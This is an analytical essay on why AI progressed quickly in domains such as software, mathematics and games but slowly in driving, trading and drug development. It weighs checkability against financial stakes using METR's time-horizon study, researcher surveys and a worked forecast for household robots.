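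## What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The size of the financial reward is a poor predictor of how quickly AI progressed. AI quickly became good at finding software flaws, where the rewards are large, but also at mathematics, where they are small. AI took many years to learn to drive, although companies spent tens of billions of dollars on the problem.

The table compares six features of each domain with its speed of progress. A domain counts as fast if AI made a large, measured gain in it within about two years. The table lists drug discovery as "drugs that help patients" because AI got better at designing molecules much sooner. Progress should be fast where the stake is large, no opponent adapts, success is easy to check, results arrive within a day, errors in training do no harm, or general-purpose models help a lot. The last row shows how many domains fit each expectation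 on its own.

| Domain | Financial stake | Adapting opponent | Checkability | Feedback time for one attempt | Cost of an error in training | Spill-over from general models | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in smart contracts | large | yes | high | minutes | none | large | fast |
| Flaws in ordinary software | large | yes | high | minutes to hours | almost none | large | fast |
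| Writing software | very large | no | high | seconds to hours | almost none | large | fast |
| Financial trading | very large | yes | low (luck hides skill) | same day | none with simulated money | large | slow in public results |
| Driving | very large | no | low (serious crashes are rare) | minutes | injury or death | some | slow |
| Drugs that help patients | very large | no | low (trials are slow and costly) | years | harm to patients | some | slow |
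| Poker and Go | small | yes | high | minutes | none | little | fast |
| Protein structure | small | no | high | seconds | none | little | fast |
| Mathematics | small | no | high | seconds to hours | none | large | fast |
| Domains sorted correctly | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | |

Feedback time explains the difference between fast and slow cases less well than checkability does, because it ignores how reliable the feedback is. A trader knows the same day whether a trade made money, and a self-driving car usually finishes a trip without crashing, but a single profitable trade or safe trip is weak evidence of skill.

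Some of the ratings are debatable. A developer can't legally keep stolen money, and excluding it from the stake in the two kinds of hacking would cut the financial-stake score from three to one. Poker would count as slow, even though a computer can score a hand instantly, if we measured from the first poker research in Sandholm's laboratory, more than a decade before Libratus. Anyone who rates checkability today also knows how each case turned out, which makes it tempting to call a slow domain hard to check.

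Nine cases would be too few to show that checkability separates the fast domains from the slow ones, even if the ratings were perfect. A worthless feature that labelled three of the nine domains "slow" at random would pick the right three once in 84 tries. Those odds would be strong evidence for checkability if the cases were independent, but the two kinds of hacking, programming and recent mathematics all improved through the same general-purpose models, so they are closer to one case than four. Merging them leaves six cases, three of them slow, and a random label would then pick the right three once in 20 tries. With six such features, the chance that at least one picks the right three is about one in four.

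In most of these domains, attempts that are easy to check are also harmless when they fail. Trading is the exception, because practising with simulated money is harmless but gives unreliable results. The evidence that ease of checking matters more than the harm from errors therefore depends on trading alone, where the best systems are also most likely to be secret.

### METR's comparison across domains

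Measuring every domain on the same scale would be better. METR tried this in July 2025 by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, without running new tests. It looked for benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some evidence of how long the tasks take people.

METR's model assumes that the odds of failure grow by a constant factor each time a task takes people twice as long. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, for which METR makes a correction, the odds of failure are

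e^(β × log₂(t/h))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β measures how strongly length affects difficulty. At t = h the odds are even. On METR's own software tasks β was about 0.6, so doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

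METR could estimate both h and β for benchmarks that publish scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. In the example above, a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at each of the three lengths would give an average score of 50%, so METR would read a score of 50% as a horizon of one hour. This estimate can be badly wrong if length affects difficulty more or less than it does in software.

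METR had to use a different method for driving. It took the average distance Tesla's system covered before a driver had to take over, converted it to time, and calculated the length of drive the system would complete without a takeover 50% of the time. If drivers take over once an hour on average, that length is about 42 minutes.

| Domain | Time horizon around early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
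| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driving system | not comparable | about 20 months |

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was about two years behind, consistent with the 21 to 27 months it takes to close a 40- to 100-fold gap at a doubling time of four months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of that gap. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, reports them in more than 75% of the failures examined. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying code.

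The ranking fits poorly with the claim that money speeds up progress. On a mock version of a school mathematics contest, the horizon doubled about every three months. At that rate it would grow 256-fold in two years, while Tesla's driving horizon would grow only 2.3-fold. The horizon for computer use, which businesses would pay for on a huge scale, grew no faster than the others.

METR warns that the results for any single benchmark are noisy. Many of the figures for how long humans take are estimates. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa, who wrote the study, timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For a set of programming problems, he relied on his memory of how long similar ones took him when he was preparing for job interviews. The Tesla figures come from surveys and tracking apps, and owners may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo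 is probably far ahead of Tesla.

A more serious problem is the choice of benchmarks. Researchers may tend to publish a benchmark when they expect models to improve on it soon, which would overrepresent fast domains in any collection of benchmarks. Computer use was the only domain with short horizons in METR's comparison, and METR was very unsure of its figures there, so it couldn't say whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. METR also left out benchmarks where length barely affects difficulty, such as one where models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones.

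Doubling times are also hard to compare when models start from different levels. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's software results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. It found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones, and that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If other domains have similar flat stretches, a short doubling time may only mean that models were crossing one.

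METR has updated its software measurements several times since the 2025 study, but in September 2026 its time horizon page still referred readers to that study for other domains. Later estimates of the doubling time for hacking, roughly five to six months, fall within the range METR found for software and mathematics.

### The case for checkability

Jason Wei, an AI researcher who has worked at Google and OpenAI, proposed what he calls the verifier's law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task as solutions become easier to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five properties that make checking useful for training:

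- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes only seconds
- a developer can check many solutions at once
- the score closely matches the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse

He reasons that a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and these properties let it make more of them, each based on better information. He thinks the speed of these adjustments explains why AI has progressed so much faster in digital work than in the physical world. He gives designing a new diet as an example of a task that is hard to check, since anyone can propose a diet in a minute but testing it takes years.

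Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked on Tesla's driving system, similarly argues in *Verifiability* that it matters whether a model can practise the task. To practise, the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts and receive an automatic reward. Driving doesn't allow a fresh start after a crash, and drug trials don't allow enough attempts. Karpathy expects AI to improve at tasks that don't meet these conditions only if training on other tasks happens to carry over, or through weaker methods such as imitation.

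Wei supports his law by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all of them are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he says, hard-to-check benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. Few well-known benchmarks cover hard-to-check tasks, so it is hard to tell how much AI has improved at them.

Trading is a more demanding test of the law. It has four of Wei's five properties, because everyone agrees that profit is the aim, the score is instant and exact, a computer can simulate thousands of strategies at once, and those strategies can be ranked by their returns. It lacks the fifth, a close match between score and quality, because luck can hide skill for years. Trading therefore contradicts a loose version of the law, that AI will master any task with a numerical score, but not the version that requires all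 five properties.

Even with a reliable score, trading would be harder to practise than Go. A Go program can play against copies of itself, but past prices don't show how other traders would have responded to a model's trades. The law also describes only how easily AI can learn a task, and a skilled trading system might still earn nothing.

Forecasting is a stronger counterexample. Forecasts are hard to check because outcomes arrive weeks or months later, and one outcome is poor evidence of whether a probability was right. Yet AI bots went from far behind professional forecasters to roughly equal with them in about a year. If forecasting were added to the table, it would be the first case that checkability predicts wrongly. General-purpose models probably brought most of the improvement, so progress can spill over into domains where a model can't easily practise.

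Checking also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If a model works for a million tokens (words or parts of words) and then receives only a pass or fail result, that result contains at most one bit of information, the same as a coin toss. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that this kind of training provides roughly a millionth as much information as learning from existing text with the same amount of computing. Developers can reduce the problem by scoring intermediate steps, if they can tell which steps were good. Software may therefore lose some of its advantage as developers move from hour-long tasks to month-long ones.

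The explanations based on money and checkability overlap, because developers can pay for ways to check results. To train models to use websites, they buy working copies of real sites in which a program can check whether the model completed an order. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a small sum for OpenAI. But no one can buy a similar way to find out within a day whether a drug slows a disease that develops over ten years.

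Karpathy now includes money in his account. In an April 2026 talk, he said models improve most at tasks that are checkable and that "labs care" about, and that developers build more training tasks where the economic value is greater (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). As an example of developers' influence, he said he thinks GPT-4 played chess much better than its predecessor because someone at OpenAI added a large amount of chess data. This example shows that developers' choices matter, but not that money directs them.

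An AI-written summary of the talk, published by Karpathy, gives a rough formula that multiplies checkability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Economic value probably shouldn't be a separate factor. If it works by attracting training attention, the formula counts it twice. Mathematics also improved quickly with little market of its own. Karpathy said in a post about the talk that he was still not fully satisfied with the explanation.

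### What researchers think half the money would have cost

Few people have directly estimated how AI progress depends on funding. The best-known attempt is a question in the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The survey asked machine learning researchers how much less progress they would have expected over the past decade if one input had been smaller. The last column shows their median answers converted into the exponent b from the earlier model, where progress grows as effort raised to the power b.

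| Change to the past decade | Progress lost (median answer) | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% | 0.42 |
| Half as much funding | 35% | 0.62 |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% | 1 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 1 |
| Hardware prices fell 5-fold, not 20-fold | 60% | 0.66 or more |

Researchers thus expected diminishing but substantial returns. If the exponent b for funding were 0.62, ten times the money would bring about four times the progress. The effect of hardware looks largest partly because the hardware question involved a larger cut, in which a dollar would have bought only a quarter as much computing by the end of the period.

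Respondents expected that halving funding would have slowed progress less than halving the work on training data alone. These answers seem inconsistent, because half the funding would presumably have meant less work on data as well as fewer researchers and less hardware. Different groups may have answered the two questions, since each person received a random selection of the survey's questions. Laboratories with less money might also have protected their spending on data. Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied.

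*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents again thought that slower falls in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most. But progress in algorithms, which had tied for second the year before, was now among the least important inputs, along with researcher effort. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

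In a survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more researchers named talent than computing power as important to a project's success and as a limit on which projects they pursue. They also cited a lack of data more often than a lack of computing power as a reason for rejecting a project. If talent is the tighter limit, extra money will help most where it can attract people who already have the right skills.

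None of these surveys asked about individual domains. If funding for driving had halved while the rest of AI kept its funding, driving would still have gained from better neural networks developed elsewhere. But a domain that depends on its own data and staff could lose more progress than the average for the whole field.

### How cases can mislead

People remember the problems that AI solved. Suppose researchers work on 200 problems with small financial stakes and 50 with large ones, and AI makes fast progress on 10 of the low-stakes problems and 15 of the high-stakes ones. The rate of fast progress would then be six times as high for the high-stakes problems, 30% against 5%. But someone who looked only at the 25 successes would see that 10 involved little money, and might conclude that money hardly matters.

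The nine domains in the table have this flaw. Games, proteins and mathematics are there because AI succeeded at them, so all three count against financial stakes as an explanation for fast progress. The table has no row for a problem with little money behind it that a few researchers tried for years and abandoned. A fairer sample would start with a list compiled without regard to AI's successes, such as every occupation in a national census or every benchmark published in one year, and track every entry whether or not AI succeeded at it.

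Strong AI capability can also attract money, rather than result from it. Anthropic's coding revenue mostly came after its models had become good at coding, so someone comparing domains in 2026 could easily mistake an effect of capability for its cause. Knowing whether the money or the capability came first helps, but it doesn't settle the question, because investors fund progress they expect. Domains where results are easy to check may also both attract investors and progress faster, in which case investment and progress would rise together even if the extra money achieved nothing.

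Economists deal with this by looking for a change in the reward that has nothing to do with the technology, as Acemoglu and Linn did with the ageing of the American population. Researchers could try something similar in AI with Apple, which raised its top bounty in October 2025. They could compare how quickly AI then improved at finding flaws in Apple's software and in similar software whose bounties stayed the same. General improvements in AI would affect both, so if AI improved faster on Apple's software, the bounty would be a plausible cause, unless Apple raised it because it expected such attacks to become easier.

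A third mistake is to treat deployment as a measure of capability. Waymo's rides grew rapidly between 2024 and early 2026, but a company can double its rides by doubling its fleet, without improving the software. Deployment can also understate capability, as it did when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. It is safer to give each year's best system the same test, and to record when a system first passes separately from when it goes on sale.

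### Questions for a new domain, applied to household robots

These comparisons suggest questions to ask before forecasting progress in an unfamiliar domain. The table lists the answers for a robot that does ordinary chores, unsupervised, in a home that is new to it.

| Question | Household robots |
|---|---|
| What must the system do, and what test would show it? | Finish a day's chores in unfamiliar homes without help |
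| How much money could the developer keep? | A lot. Ten million households paying $3,000 a year would bring in $30 billion, before the cost of the robots |
| Is effort new and growing quickly? | Robotics is an old field, but large investments in general-purpose home robots are recent |
| Can a machine check an attempt cheaply, quickly and reliably? | Often for a folded shirt, less often for a tidy room |
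| How many attempts can the system make? | Many in simulation, far fewer with real objects |
| What does an error cost? | A broken plate, or a fire |
| Does an opponent adapt? | No |
| How much do general-purpose models help? | A lot with instructions and planning, less with grip and touch |
| What could delay deployment afterwards? | Price, repairs, insurance and privacy |

The answers on practice and errors give less reason to expect fast progress than the money does. If a robot needs two minutes to fold a shirt and one to crumple it again, it can make 20 attempts an hour, and 1,000 robots working day and night can make 480,000 a day. More money would buy more robots. But after the first few million attempts in a laboratory, the robots would learn more from unfamiliar clothes, furniture and lighting than from another identical shirt, and that variety is harder to buy than more robots.

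Chores also require high reliability. Suppose a robot handles 100 breakable objects a day and drops one in 1,000. It would work well in a short demonstration but break something every ten days. To break only one object a year, it would have to drop no more than one in 36,500. Developers could test this quickly. By the rule used for cars, they would need about 110,000 handlings without a breakage, which 100 robots could complete in 11 days.

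Serious accidents are much harder to rule out. If buyers or regulators would accept one serious accident per 10,000 robot-years of use, developers would need about 30,000 robot-years without one to show that their robots met that standard, which would take a test fleet of 1,000 robots 30 years. A company could avoid most of this problem by making a robot too light and weak to hurt anyone and keeping it away from the stove. Robots should therefore become reliable at folding laundry well before cooking or looking after children, even if parents would pay far more for childcare.

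A numerical forecast depends most on the choice of trend. Suppose the best robots can work in a strange home for ten minutes before they need help, and the goal is eight hours. That is about 5.6 doublings, which would take just under two years at software's pace of one doubling every four months, but more than nine years at the Tesla driving system's pace of one every 20 months. METR collected scores for 18 simulated robot tasks in its 2025 study but drew no conclusions about robots, so there is no good measured trend for them.

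In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave at least an even chance that folding laundry would be feasible for AI within ten years. They expected wiring a new house to take 17 years, and proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish to take 22. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Less than three years after the survey, AI had solved every problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath. Answering those problems isn't the same as writing a publishable proof, but the result suggests that researchers gave too little weight to how easily a machine can check mathematics.

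A reasonable first forecast is that household robots will progress at a pace between those of software and driving, closer to software for light, harmless chores and closer to driving for the rest. News of another large investment should change this forecast only a little, unless the money pays for practice in many different homes. Two technical results should change it much more: a simulator accurate enough that robots trained in it can handle real cloth and dishes, and a general-purpose model that can control an unfamiliar robot well with hardly any practice on it.
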